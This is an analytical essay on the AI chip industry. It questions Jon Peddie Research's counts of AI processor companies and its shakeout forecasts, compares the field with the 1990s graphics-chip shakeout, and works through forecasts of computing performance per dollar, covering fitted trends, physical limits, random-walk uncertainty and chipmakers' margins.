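Jon Peddie Research's figures for the end of 2025 come from *JPR Releases Q4 2025 AI Processors Market Update* (Wong, 2026). The next set comes from *Jon Peddie Research releases its Q1’26 AI Processors Quarterly Update series report* (Peddie), and the latest from *There are 11 types of AI processors* (Peddie, 2026). The September investment figure comes from *Too many AI chips, too few customers* (Peddie, 2026).

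| Period | Companies | Startups and public companies | Products | Market | Invested in startups so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 137 | 102 and 35 | Not given | $387 billion | Over $13.5 billion |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 146 | 109 and 29 | Not given | $494 billion | $28 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | 135 | 99 and 36 | Not given | $493 billion | Over $28.8 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | 151 | Not given | Over 290 | Not given | Not given |
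| Third quarter 2026 | 154 | Not given | 295 | $588 billion | Over $31 billion (September) |
| 4 December 2026 | 162 operating, of 191 entrants | Not given | 399 | Not given | Over $42 billion |

Closures and acquisitions cannot explain the drop from 146 to 135 companies in early 2026, though it looks like the start of a shakeout. Peddie counted 21 acquisitions and failures by the end of 2025, and his December 2026 figures imply 29. That is eight exits in eleven months, but a net fall of 11 in one quarter requires at least 11. The firm must have changed its counting rules or cleaned up its list.

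The split for the end of 2025 is wrong too, since 109 startups and 29 public companies add up to 138, not 146. An earlier article by Peddie gave a total of 138, so somebody may have copied the split from an older edition. In the first half of 2026 Peddie counted 163 companies, well above the 135 and 151 in the quarterly reports for that half. He included 21 that had already been acquired, and without them the total is 142.

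The firm has also widened its categories. At first it counted only GPUs and NPUs (neural processing units, its general term for processors that specialise in matrix arithmetic). Peddie wrote in December that he added in-memory and dataflow chips after their makers objected. In an earlier article, he had left ordinary CPUs out of the market total because nobody can tell how much of their work is AI. By December, Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors each had a category, and an Arm chip qualified if its manufacturer presented it as an AI processor.

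In October Peddie counted 295 products in ten categories. Less than eight weeks later he counted 399 in eleven, having added a category for designs sold only as licences. The industry is very unlikely to have launched a hundred chips in that time, so at least part of the increase probably came from the added category. The number of companies rose from 154 to 162, probably in part for the same reason.

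A forecaster who subtracts one of the firm's investment totals from the next is mostly measuring changes to the database. The total more than doubled between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, which would mean that startups raised $14.5 billion in three months. The two largest rounds around that time, for Cerebras and Groq, came to less than $2 billion together. The firm also moved its starting point from 2006 to 2000, but the few AI chip startups of the early 2000s cannot have raised the difference. The total then rose by about $11 billion between late September and early December 2026. SiMa.ai, Tenstorrent and Fractile together raised about $2.4 billion that autumn, and other companies raised money too, but probably not another $8 billion.

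Peddie's market figures measure different things. His earlier article valued the market at $85 billion "today", excluding CPUs and FPGAs. In January 2026 he repeated that figure in Electronic Design and also wrote that the market would top $494 billion in 2026. The $494 billion is a forecast and appears to cover many more kinds of chip. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026 alone was more than $85 billion.

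The founding dates changed between the same two articles. Both say that foundings peaked in 2018, but the share of startups that existed by then rose from 54% to 75%. Adding a few names to a list of about 100 startups cannot change the share that much, and adding newly founded ones would lower it. The later article also says that 58% of the startups are older than Nvidia's boom, which the earlier article dates to 2023. If that date is right, the share must be at least 75%, because every startup that existed by 2018 is older than the boom. We can safely say that most of the startups came before the boom, but not how large the majority is.

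Counts of acquisitions also differ. The earlier article gives three a year since 2022, and the later one gives seven. Seven a year for four years would be 28, but the later article gives a total of 21 acquisitions and failures combined for the whole period to the end of 2025.

### Errors that affect every list

A startup in stealth, meaning one that has not yet announced itself, can stay off the lists for years. Biren started in 2019, and the Lincoln group added it in 2023, after it had "emerged from stealth mode" (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2023, *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) Update*). Moore Threads started in 2020 and first appears in the 2025 edition. Because some of the newest companies are still hidden, a chart of founding dates drawn in 2026 will show a decline after about 2021 even if people are starting companies at the same rate as before.

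Including companies with nothing to sell raises the count. The Lincoln group plotted Cornami's chip in 2020 from simulation estimates and still listed it in 2023. Jon Peddie Research includes companies that only have plans for a chip, so it can count a company years before anyone knows whether its chip works. Dormant companies are harder to spot because small companies seldom announce that they have stopped operating. The Lincoln engineers wrote only that AlphaICs did not appear to be in business. It is also possible to write off a company too early, as Mythic's recovery showed.

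Anyone who misses a company's name change will record an exit and an entry when neither occurred. Coherent Logix became HyperX Logic between the last two Lincoln surveys, and the Lincoln group linked the two names. Mergers also complicate the count. The 2025 table lists Intel and Intel Habana separately, though Intel has owned Habana since 2019. Jon Peddie Research's report for the end of 2025 includes Ainekko, which bought Esperanto's designs, so the firm may have recorded an exit and an entry for one design. It also counts Nvidia's deal with Groq as an acquisition, although Groq still exists.

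Anyone counting AI chip companies has to decide whether to include in-house teams. The Lincoln list includes Amazon, Google, Meta and Tesla, although none of them needs to sell chips. Wong names OpenAI among the companies in the report for the end of 2025, six months before OpenAI had samples of its first chip. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would count as an exit if it gave up on chips.

English-language lists also seem to miss Chinese companies. The 2025 Lincoln table includes eight but omits MetaX and Denglin, and the 2023 table omits Cambricon, even though it had been on the Shanghai stock exchange for three years.

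These errors affect the exit rate more than the total. If five of the 162 companies that Peddie counts as operating have quietly stopped work, the total falls by 3%, but exits rise by 17%, from 29 to 34.

### The turnover arithmetic

In December 2026 Peddie wrote that only 15% of the startups had been acquired or had failed. That figure matches 29 exits among 191 entrants, but the entrants include a few dozen established public companies. If all 29 exits were startups, the share of startups that had exited would be closer to 19%.

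Both figures are running totals since 2010, a starting date Peddie himself calls somewhat arbitrary, so they don't show how many companies leave in a year. Eight exits in eleven months from a starting group of 146 is about 6% a year. Going by his totals, about 24 companies joined over the same months, though some will be older companies that the firm had only just found or reclassified.

A forecast of how many companies will be left implies a yearly exit rate, as long as none join:

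*companies left = companies now × (1 − yearly exit rate)^years*

Peddie's firm predicted in its reports for the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 that about 25 specialised companies would remain by 2030. The number of companies would have to fall by about 37% a year to go from 162 to 25 in four years. About 60 would have to leave in the first year, twice as many as have left since 2010.

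| Record or forecast | Change in companies | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exits recorded in 2026 | 8 of 146 | About 6% |
| December 2026: exits more than double within two years | 162 to fewer than 133 | At least 9% |
| January 2026: 40% fall, if it takes two years | 146 to 88 | 23% |
| About 25 left at the end of 2030 | 162 to 25 | 37% |
| January 2026: 40% fall, if it takes one year | 146 to 88 | 40% |

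The required annual loss changes somewhat with how the 2030 forecast is read. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, the loss has to be 46% a year. If the count of 25 excludes about 36 public companies, the loss drops to 33%. If ten new companies joined each year, about 54% of the existing ones would have to leave annually to reach the target.

The December forecast is hard to reconcile with the one for 2030. If exits only just double in two years, 133 companies will still be operating at the end of 2028, and 57% of the remaining companies would then have to exit in each of the next two years to meet the 2030 forecast. Peddie may expect the exits to come late and suddenly, or he may no longer hold the 2030 forecast, which he did not repeat in December.

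Peddie made his boldest prediction in January 2026, when he wrote that the number of standalone suppliers would shrink by 40% "over the next year or two". He thought six startups with more than $1 billion each would probably survive, and the other hundred or so would look for buyers among 37 public companies. Each of those companies would have to buy about three startups. Ten months later the count had risen 11%, to 162. Wider categories explain part of the rise, but not the shortage of exits. A 40% fall would have required about 58 exits, and Peddie's totals show eight.

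The prediction could still come true if the decline takes two years, but nearly half of the current companies would have to leave by January 2028. In October Peddie wrote that consolidation had started, citing the sales of Hailo and Alif, though his count rose by three in the same quarter.

Some companies may be taking longer to exit. According to Peddie, the average acquired startup was seven years old, an age that companies founded in the peak year of 2018 would have reached in 2025. (He says the average covers startups founded after 2020, but none of those could be seven yet, so he probably meant 2010.) But the average leaves out companies still waiting for a buyer, and it will rise as they sell or close. Investors have also given several of the older companies enough money to develop another chip.

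### Why industries shake out

Economists have found the same pattern in many manufacturing industries: the number of producers climbs for years, then falls steeply while output keeps growing. Agarwal and Gort (1996) divide the life of a product market into five stages by net entry (companies that join minus companies that leave). A few sellers start the market, many others follow, and the number of sellers levels off, then drops, and finally settles. By Peddie's counts, AI chips are still in the second stage or entering the third.

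*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) attributes the drop to a single large innovation. In its model, one invention creates the industry and draws companies in, and a later one makes it cheaper to produce on a larger scale. The companies that master the later invention expand and push the price down until the others can no longer cover their costs. The paper fits this model to American tyre makers, whose numbers collapsed in the 1920s. The data suggest that the collapse was caused by the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916, and not by changes in car sales. The industry's other important inventions do not seem to have raised the efficient size of a factory enough to cause a second collapse.

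*Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) presents a model that needs no such trigger. Companies differ in how well they innovate, and an improvement is worth more to a company that sells more units. For example, a chip design that costs $500 million adds $500 per chip if the company sells a million chips, and $50,000 if it sells ten thousand. The larger company can therefore afford more research, which helps it grow further. As prices fall, a newcomer must be increasingly good at innovating to make a profit, until nobody enters and the weaker companies leave.

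AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms* summarises a paper by Klepper and Simons that compares these two theories with a third, from Utterback and Suarez. Utterback and Suarez argue that customers and producers settle on one dominant design, and companies then compete on how cheaply they can make it, which favours a few large ones.

The theories lead to different conclusions about the AI chip industry. Klepper's fits best because Nvidia already spreads its design and software costs over far more chips than any startup can. But his mechanism works gradually, and it can't be used to predict the year in which the number of companies will start to fall.

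A forecaster who prefers Jovanovic and MacDonald's explanation should look for a change that raises the smallest workable size of a supplier. The move from selling chips to selling whole racks could be such a change. Peddie wrote in October that inference had become "a rack-scale problem", and a startup that has to provide networking, cooling and power control as well as a processor needs far more money than one that sells a card. But startups can still sell cards and small servers to some customers, so the change is far from complete.

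Dominant-design theory suggests a later shakeout. Data-centre buyers mostly use GPUs and TPUs, which have grown more alike, but startups are still trying in-memory, dataflow and analogue chips, and investors are funding them.

Another, simpler explanation is that a wave of exits tends to follow a wave of entry, because a new company needs several years to find out whether it is any good. A chip startup may take four or five years to ship a product, and longer to learn whether customers will reorder. Peddie's firm places the surge of new companies between 2017 and 2021, so many of the exits would come in the second half of the 2020s even if nothing else changed.

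### The graphics-chip shakeout of the 1990s

Peddie's firm bases its forecast partly on the history of 3D graphics chip makers for personal computers. Peddie writes in *And then there were 13, or is it 16?* that dozens of companies entered that market in the 1990s and only AMD, Intel and Nvidia were left by 2015. Counts of graphics chip makers disagree as much as counts of AI chip companies do now.

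The trade newsletter Microprocessor Report published a list of 3D vendors every year. *3D Vendors Prepare for Rough Seas in ’98* (Glaskowsky, 1997) reported that the number had grown from 33 to 45 in six months. *Intel Stakes 3D Claim, But ATI Takes Lead* (Glaskowsky, 1999) counted 52, and *PC 3D Prepares for PlayStation* (Glaskowsky, 2000) counted 36. Two later accounts disagree about the peak. *Famous Graphics Chips* (Peddie, 2023) puts it in 1998, while *Famous graphics Chips* (Dow), written for Peddie's firm, gives a much higher number for 1996.

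| Date | Glaskowsky | Peddie | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | | | 20 |
| 1996 | | | 70 |
| June 1997 | 33 | | |
| December 1997 | 45 | | |
| 1998 | 52 (January 1999) | 47 | |
| 1999 | 36 (January 2000) | 31 | |
| 2000 | | 15 | 12 |

Dow includes companies that had only announced plans to make a chip, which may explain why his peak count is so high. Glaskowsky's count fell from 52 to 36 partly because he had made his criteria for inclusion stricter. Most of the companies he dropped still existed but had moved to embedded products. Only one major chip maker, Number Nine, closed in 1999.

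The later accounts imply that the number of graphics companies fell by 44% a year from 1998 to 2000 (Peddie) or 36% a year from 1996 to 2000 (Dow). For the forecast of 25 AI chip companies by 2030 to be right, their number would have to fall by about 37% a year, which would require a shakeout about as fast as the one in graphics.

People who watched the graphics industry expected the collapse too early. Some had predicted it for 1997, and in December of that year Glaskowsky wrote that it would come "sooner or later". A year later he noted that it still hadn't happened, and estimated that the solution was at least a year away. In January 2000 he led with the news that the market was stabilising, though he also warned of a tougher year ahead. By Peddie's count, half of the remaining companies had gone by the end of 2000. Peddie's failed prediction for 2026 is therefore weak evidence that no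 shakeout is coming, but it does show how hard it is to predict the date of a shakeout from the number of companies.

Exits had been rising before the graphics collapse. During 1998, seven of the 45 companies on Glaskowsky's list left it, or 16%, while at least 14 joined. The recorded exit rate for AI chip companies is still about 6%.

Several causes of the graphics shakeout have counterparts today. Glaskowsky wrote in early 1999 that only venture capital was keeping some of the companies in business, and that funding became scarce when the internet bubble deflated. A new generation of chips arrived every year, and each was harder to design. Intel and others built graphics into the chip sets that every PC needed, and by 1999 these integrated products had 22% of the market. Makers of edge accelerators face a similar threat because phone, PC and car processors increasingly include AI circuits.

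Many of the later graphics companies aimed at niches to avoid competing with the leaders. Peddie describes a similar choice by most AI chip founders, who gave up on catching Nvidia and turned to small devices. Niches helped the graphics companies for a while. Glaskowsky reported that all the previous year's niche entrants had survived 1998, but thought a dozen makers of chips for professional design work were far too many for that market.

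The comparison is also weaker because graphics companies mostly competed for one place in one kind of machine, so a PC maker that chose ATI had no use for a rival's chip. AI chip companies sell to data centres, carmakers, camera makers and makers of hearing devices, and success in one of these markets does little harm to companies in another. American laser makers went more than 30 years without a shakeout while different lasers served different uses. Their numbers began to fall in the 1990s, after one type of laser had improved enough to compete in several of those markets. No type of AI chip has done this. Data-centre hardware, for example, is far too large and power-hungry for a camera.

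Another difference is that the shakeout in 3D graphics decided who would lead the market. In 1998 Nvidia was fourth, with 9% of the chips sold, and Glaskowsky thought ATI might be the only company not at risk of failing the next year. In AI chips, suppliers of GPUs already have 94% of the market by Peddie's estimate, so dozens of the other companies could vanish with little effect on what most customers buy.

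Some of today's companies also have backers who may keep supporting them when venture capitalists stop investing, such as governments that want a domestic supplier and cloud companies that save money with their own chips. Such support can bring new companies into an industry after a shakeout, as it did in graphics. SIGGRAPH's *2022 Was the Rise of GPU Suppliers* (2023) counted 19 companies designing GPUs for PCs, phones and other devices, including Moore Threads and MetaX, which started more than a decade after the graphics shakeout.

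Independent companies that sell data-centre chips and depend on private investment most resemble the graphics startups of 1998. They compete for many of the same customers, have the highest design costs and would suffer first if funding became scarce. A rapid shakeout is much more plausible among them than across the whole list, so Peddie's total could still be well above 25 in 2030 even if most of them have disappeared.

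## How far the trend in performance per dollar can be extrapolated

Forecasters usually predict the price of computing by extending a past trend, since nobody knows which companies will be selling chips in ten years. Published trends for AI chips range from about 30% to about 70% more computing per dollar each year. Over ten years, the lower rate gives a 14-fold gain and the higher one about 200-fold.

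### How researchers fit the trend

A researcher collects a set of chips with their release dates, peak speeds and prices, adjusts the prices for inflation, and divides speed by price. Technical gains tend to multiply, so the researcher takes the logarithm of each result and fits a straight line against the date:

*log₁₀(performance per dollar) = a + b × year*

The slope *b* gives the rate of improvement, and 0.301 ÷ *b* gives the doubling time, because 0.301 is the logarithm of 2. The research organisation Epoch AI fitted such a line to 33 chips used in machine learning between 2010 and 2023. The slope was about 0.14, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. Refitting the line to a thousand random resamples of the data gave a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years for the doubling time. Over ten years, that interval corresponds to gains of anywhere from 11-fold to 76-fold.

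Prices are the weakest part of the data because large buyers negotiate them in private. Google's TPUs had no sale price, so Epoch AI estimated one from the cloud rental price, assuming a 40% profit margin. In a separate analysis, Epoch divided the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so each chip's price included a share of the server's cost.

How speed is measured also matters. The 33-chip fit was based on speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out the matrix units and shorter number formats that AI developers mostly use. By that measure, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best performance per dollar in the sample, but it is a gaming card without the fast links between chips that large training runs need.

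A fall in cost is also easy to confuse with a rise in performance per dollar. If cost falls by 30% a year, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43 times as much computing each year, and about 35 times as much after ten years. If performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, the ten-year gain is only 14-fold. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it reported that leading chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, whereas Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, used Epoch AI's data and found that the cost of 16-bit computing falls by 30% a year.

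The table converts the main estimates to the same terms. It includes a general figure from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain per dollar | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, hardware database | Leading chips | 30% | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Chip generations since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years | 16-fold |
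| Epoch AI, 2010–2023 | 33 chips at 32 bits | 39% | 2.1 years | 27-fold |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs at 16 bits | 43% | 1.9 years | 35-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 24 chips, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs, each at its lowest number format | 69% | 1.3 years | 196-fold |

### The average dollar since 2023

The estimate weighted by spending is the most useful to a forecaster because it covers the chips that companies actually bought. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the chips sold and divides it by the total spent on them. It measures speed as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision gets the same score. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

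The range of possible futures is wider than that interval, which describes how well a line fits 12 past quarters. Between the first and last quarters, average performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, or roughly 40% a year. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. The series thus covers only one large change of generation, and the slope of the line depends on when in the period that change happened.

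Some of the gain in performance per dollar came from lower prices and a changing mix of sales, not from better chips. The H100's price fell enough after inflation that it delivered 25% more per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, a gain of about 8% a year. In late 2024, a tenth of spending went on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules for China and that offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Removing the H20 from that quarter's figures raises the average by about 9%, so the trend also got a boost when H20 sales later ended.

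Inflation can cause another error. Without adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar grows 45% a year, or 41-fold over ten years, compared with 54-fold after adjustment. A forecaster who divides a budget in future dollars by a price in today's dollars will overstate the computing the budget buys.

All these estimates use peak arithmetic speed, but the speed of text generation depends mainly on memory bandwidth, as the roofline rule implies. Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, cost $5,700 and could read 732 GB a second from memory. The H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022 and could read 3,350 GB a second. By Epoch AI's figures, arithmetic per dollar rose 17-fold between the two chips, but memory bandwidth per dollar fell by about a quarter.

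Peak speed can also understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The inference measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so newer systems had apparently improved more on this kind of work than in peak speed.

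### Gains that run out

Extrapolating a fitted line assumes that all past progress can be repeated, but chipmakers can make some improvements only once. In a talk at the 2023 Hot Chips conference, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained how inference on a single Nvidia chip had become about a thousand times faster in roughly ten years. He credited shorter number formats with a factor of 16, specialised instructions with 12.5, better manufacturing processes with 2.5 and sparsity with 2.

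Chipmakers can gain little more speed from shorter number formats. Zheng and colleagues' two rates differ by a factor of about 5.5 over ten years. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so chipmakers would have to halve the bits about two and a half times per decade to produce that difference. The latest chips already use 4-bit numbers, so in ten years chips would need numbers of about 0.7 bits. Going from 4 bits to 1, the minimum for an ordinary number, would make chips only about four times faster. Epoch AI likewise concludes that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

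Experts have declared the limit too early before, as the Lincoln group did with 4-bit weights in 2019. A forecaster could reasonably allow for one more halving of bit width, but extending the 41% yearly fall in cost for ten years assumes more than two.

Specialised instructions reduce the work of controlling each calculation. An ordinary instruction may perform one multiplication, while a matrix instruction performs hundreds, so the chip has fewer instructions to fetch and decode. This gain is also limited, because control circuits already took up only 2% of Google's first TPU.

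The fitted trend depends strongly on whether it includes the introduction of Nvidia's matrix units, called tensor cores, with the V100 in 2017. Zheng and colleagues put the price of a trillion 16-bit operations a second at $92 for the V100 and $16 for the B200 of 2024, a fall of 22% a year. Starting one generation earlier, with the P100, makes the fall 30% a year, because the P100 cost $5,700 for about 21 trillion operations a second, or roughly $270 per trillion. A forecaster who extends the 30% rate assumes that something as useful as the tensor core will come along again. At 22%, performance per dollar would rise about 12-fold in ten years, instead of 35-fold at 30%.

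Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's version doubles peak speed when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Many developers do not prune their models to fit that pattern, so they get none of the gain. A chip could skip more multiplications if more of the weights were zero, but setting more weights to zero may make the network less accurate.

Manufacturing improvements are the most repeatable source of gains, but the factor of 2.5 that Dally attributes to them over ten years is only about 10% a year. That figure probably understates their contribution. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, while Nvidia's flagship of 2012 had about 7 billion, and designers needed many of the extra transistors for the matrix units, whose contribution Dally counts under instructions. Epoch AI estimates that operations per second have grown by around 20% a year, excluding gains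 from tensor cores and shorter number formats. At constant chip prices, that rate would give a sixfold gain in performance per dollar over ten years.

### The accelerator wall and physical limits

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) argues that specialised chips depend on better transistors more than their makers' results suggest. Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the data sheets of thousands of chips to estimate how much of each improvement came from transistors, and attributed the rest to specialisation. In mature applications such as Bitcoin mining, most of the improvement came from transistors. There are only so many useful ways to arrange a fixed number of transistors for a given calculation, so they expect the gains from specialisation to shrink once transistors stop improving.

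AI developers can change the calculations their chips perform, whereas Bitcoin's rules fix what a mining chip has to compute. Neural networks can use shorter numbers or activate only some of their weights, and much of Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from changes of this kind. This flexibility is a weaker reason to expect large gains over the next decade because number formats can't get much shorter, but developers can still adapt their networks to the hardware in other ways.

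Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch estimated the physical limits on GPU progress in *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). They found that smaller transistors and more cores explained almost all progress in a sample of 1,948 GPUs. They predicted that transistors would stop shrinking between 2027 and 2035, ending GPU progress at a 32-bit speed of between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's L40 had already reached about 90 trillion by 2023, so even the upper limit was only about 11 times as fast.

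That model describes a conventional GPU doing 32-bit arithmetic. It leaves out tensor cores and number formats shorter than 32 bits. Companies can also put several processor dies in one package, as Nvidia did with the B200, but the extra silicon costs money, so this approach raises speed per chip more than speed per dollar.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much more energy-efficient conventional chips could become. It adds up the least energy a chip could need to switch its transistors and move signals along its wires, plus the energy lost to leaking current. Its central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of the time. Epoch's recent overview reports that efficiency grows by 40% a year and doubles every 2.7 years, but 40% growth would double it in 2.1 years. At these rates, a 200-fold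 gain would take 16 to 21 years, which puts the limit around 2040.

A limit on energy efficiency does not directly limit price. A chip that draws 1,000 watts uses about $980 of electricity a year, including cooling, if electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour and overhead adds 40%, as Zheng and colleagues assume. Over five years that is about $4,900, while a B200 costs $30,000 to $40,000. Hardware could therefore become much cheaper per operation before electricity became the main expense. If chip prices fell close to production cost, however, electricity would be nearly as large an expense as the chip, and the energy limit would matter much sooner.

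### Putting a range around the forecast

Even if the causes of progress stay the same, some years will be better than others. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, provide a way to calculate how much these differences add up to. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock*

μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper, and *K* is the standard deviation of the shocks. Because the logarithm is natural, *K* = 0.2 means that cost typically ends a year about 20% above or below its expected value.

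A forecaster who uses a regression line expects prices to return to it after a bad year. In a random walk, the setback is permanent, and the next forecast starts from the new level. Shocks therefore accumulate, and the range of likely outcomes widens the further ahead one forecasts.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take today's cost and add τ times the average change over the last *m* years. Two things can make the forecast wrong. The future shocks add up to a variance of *K²τ*. The estimated average is also uncertain, with a variance of *K²/m*, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies that variance by τ². The total is:

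*forecast variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)*

With *K* = 0.2 and ten years of data, the variance of a ten-year forecast is 0.04 × (10 + 10), or 0.8, and the standard deviation is about 0.89. The scale is logarithmic, so this means a factor of e^0.89, or about 2.4, in either direction. For a central forecast of a 35-fold gain, the range is about 14-fold to 87-fold at one standard deviation and 6-fold to 212-fold at two. The wider range includes every estimate in the table above.

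Even if unlimited past observations made the estimated average exact, future shocks would still leave the forecast uncertain by a factor of 1.9. With only three yearly changes to estimate from, about as many as Epoch's spending-weighted series covers, the factor would be 3.7.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting from past dates and comparing the results with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors and solar panels to beer, basing each on the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the predicted rate, but the simple formula underestimated the average squared error by a factor of about two. Good and bad years tended to cluster, which makes long-run outcomes vary more. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a parameter of 0.63, which they chose to match the observed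 errors.

A *K* of 0.2 is low for computer hardware. Farmer and Lafond measured 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. They found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, and their fitted relation gives a *K* of about 0.29 for a technology whose cost falls by 30% a year. The table shows the resulting factors for a ten-year forecast from ten years of data.

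| *K* | Basis | Factor either way, simple formula | Factor either way, allowing for runs of good and bad years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Illustration | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.24 | Transistors | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.29 | Relation between speed of progress and shocks | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.38 | DRAM | 5.5 | 9.6 |

These differences affect the probability that the gain will fall far short of the forecast. If the central forecast is again a 35-fold gain, the probability of getting less than tenfold is about 8% with *K* = 0.2 and the simple formula, and about 23% with *K* = 0.29 and the allowance for runs. Both calculations treat *K* as known, and estimating it from ten years of data would widen the ranges a little more.

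Another method predicts cost from the total number of units ever produced, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that this method performed only slightly better than extrapolating over time. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

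### Why a new kind of chip may not fit

The random-walk model assumes that the average rate of progress and the size of the shocks stay constant for each technology. Farmer and Lafond tested it only on technologies that had clearly improved. They started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Even among the remaining 53, progress at longer horizons tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although the evidence for this was clear only beyond 11 years.

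A startup's first chip has no price history, so a forecaster has to extrapolate from the trend for other chips, usually Nvidia's. That trend may be wrong for the new chip if its design depends on different inputs. For example, an SRAM-based chip will not benefit from cheaper HBM, and an optical chip may improve with better lasers rather than smaller transistors.

The new chip might also bring a sudden jump. With *K* = 0.2, a fivefold fall in cost in a single year would be a shock of about eight standard deviations, or six if the trend already predicts a 30% fall. A shock of either size is practically impossible under the model, yet startups often promise improvements this large.

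Several of the 53 technologies went through abrupt changes of trend, but Farmer and Lafond still found little evidence of errors more extreme than the model predicts. One likely reason is that buyers take years to switch, so the average price of computing changes more slowly than the price of the best new product, as it did when Blackwell replaced the H100. A real jump in one startup's performance per dollar may therefore barely affect the average.

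The unit of measurement can also change. Farmer and Lafond describe this as a problem throughout technology forecasting, citing television sets, which improved so much that an old one and a new one are hardly the same product. An operation per second on a chip that can run only small image networks is worth less than one on a GPU that can run almost anything. A forecaster who adds the more limited chip to the trend will record a fall in price that most buyers cannot benefit from.

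### The gap between price and production cost

The trends above track the prices buyers pay, which include the chipmaker's profit. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the HBM in a B200 costs $2,900 and the advanced packaging $1,100. The processor dies make up less than 15% of the production cost. Most of the rest goes to the circuit board, power components, assembly, and units that fail during packaging.

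Epoch AI estimated the chip's total production cost by simulating many combinations of plausible values, such as $14 to $17 per gigabyte of HBM and a share of usable dies between 40% and 70%. Its range for the total is $5,700 to $7,300. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, the production cost is 18% of the price, so Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is about 82%.

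A formula separates the technical trend from the commercial one:

*performance per dollar of price = performance per dollar of production cost × (1 − gross margin)*

If competition forced Nvidia's margin on the B200 down to 50%, the price would fall from $35,000 to $12,800, and each dollar would buy 2.7 times as much computing without any technical progress. Technical progress that cut the cost of computing by 30% a year would take almost three years to do the same. Selling the chip at its production cost of $6,400 would equal nearly five years of progress, but Nvidia could not do that for long because that figure leaves out research, chip design and software. Nvidia also sells most of its Blackwell chips as part of larger systems, probably at lower margins, so competition may lower prices by less than the margin on a single chip would allow.

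A change in margin would also distort later forecasts. Suppose Nvidia's margin fell to 50% over five years while production cost per operation kept falling by 30% a year. Measured performance per dollar would grow by about 75% a year instead of 43%. A forecaster who extended that rate for another decade would be assuming that Nvidia could keep cutting its margin even after it had no profit left.

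Margins can also fall. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis estimated the H100's gross margin at above 85%. If this and the B200 estimate are both right, B200 buyers gained a little from a lower margin as well as from a better chip. But the two organisations may have counted costs differently, so the comparison cannot establish that the margin fell.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while Nvidia's GB200, a version of the B200, offers 1.8 times. But the TPU figure uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and the Nvidia figure uses what customers pay Nvidia. Dividing the GB200's performance by the B200's production cost would raise the 1.8 to about 10. Most of the TPU's apparent advantage therefore comes from Google not having to pay Nvidia's margin.

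Epoch AI estimates that the components of four leading designers' chips cost about $53 billion in 2025. Its separate series on performance per dollar implies that buyers spent about $196 billion on chips that year, or 3.7 times as much. The spending figure includes some additional suppliers, so the true ratio is probably a little lower. If margins across the market fell to zero, computing per dollar would therefore rise less than fourfold, and this gain could happen only once.

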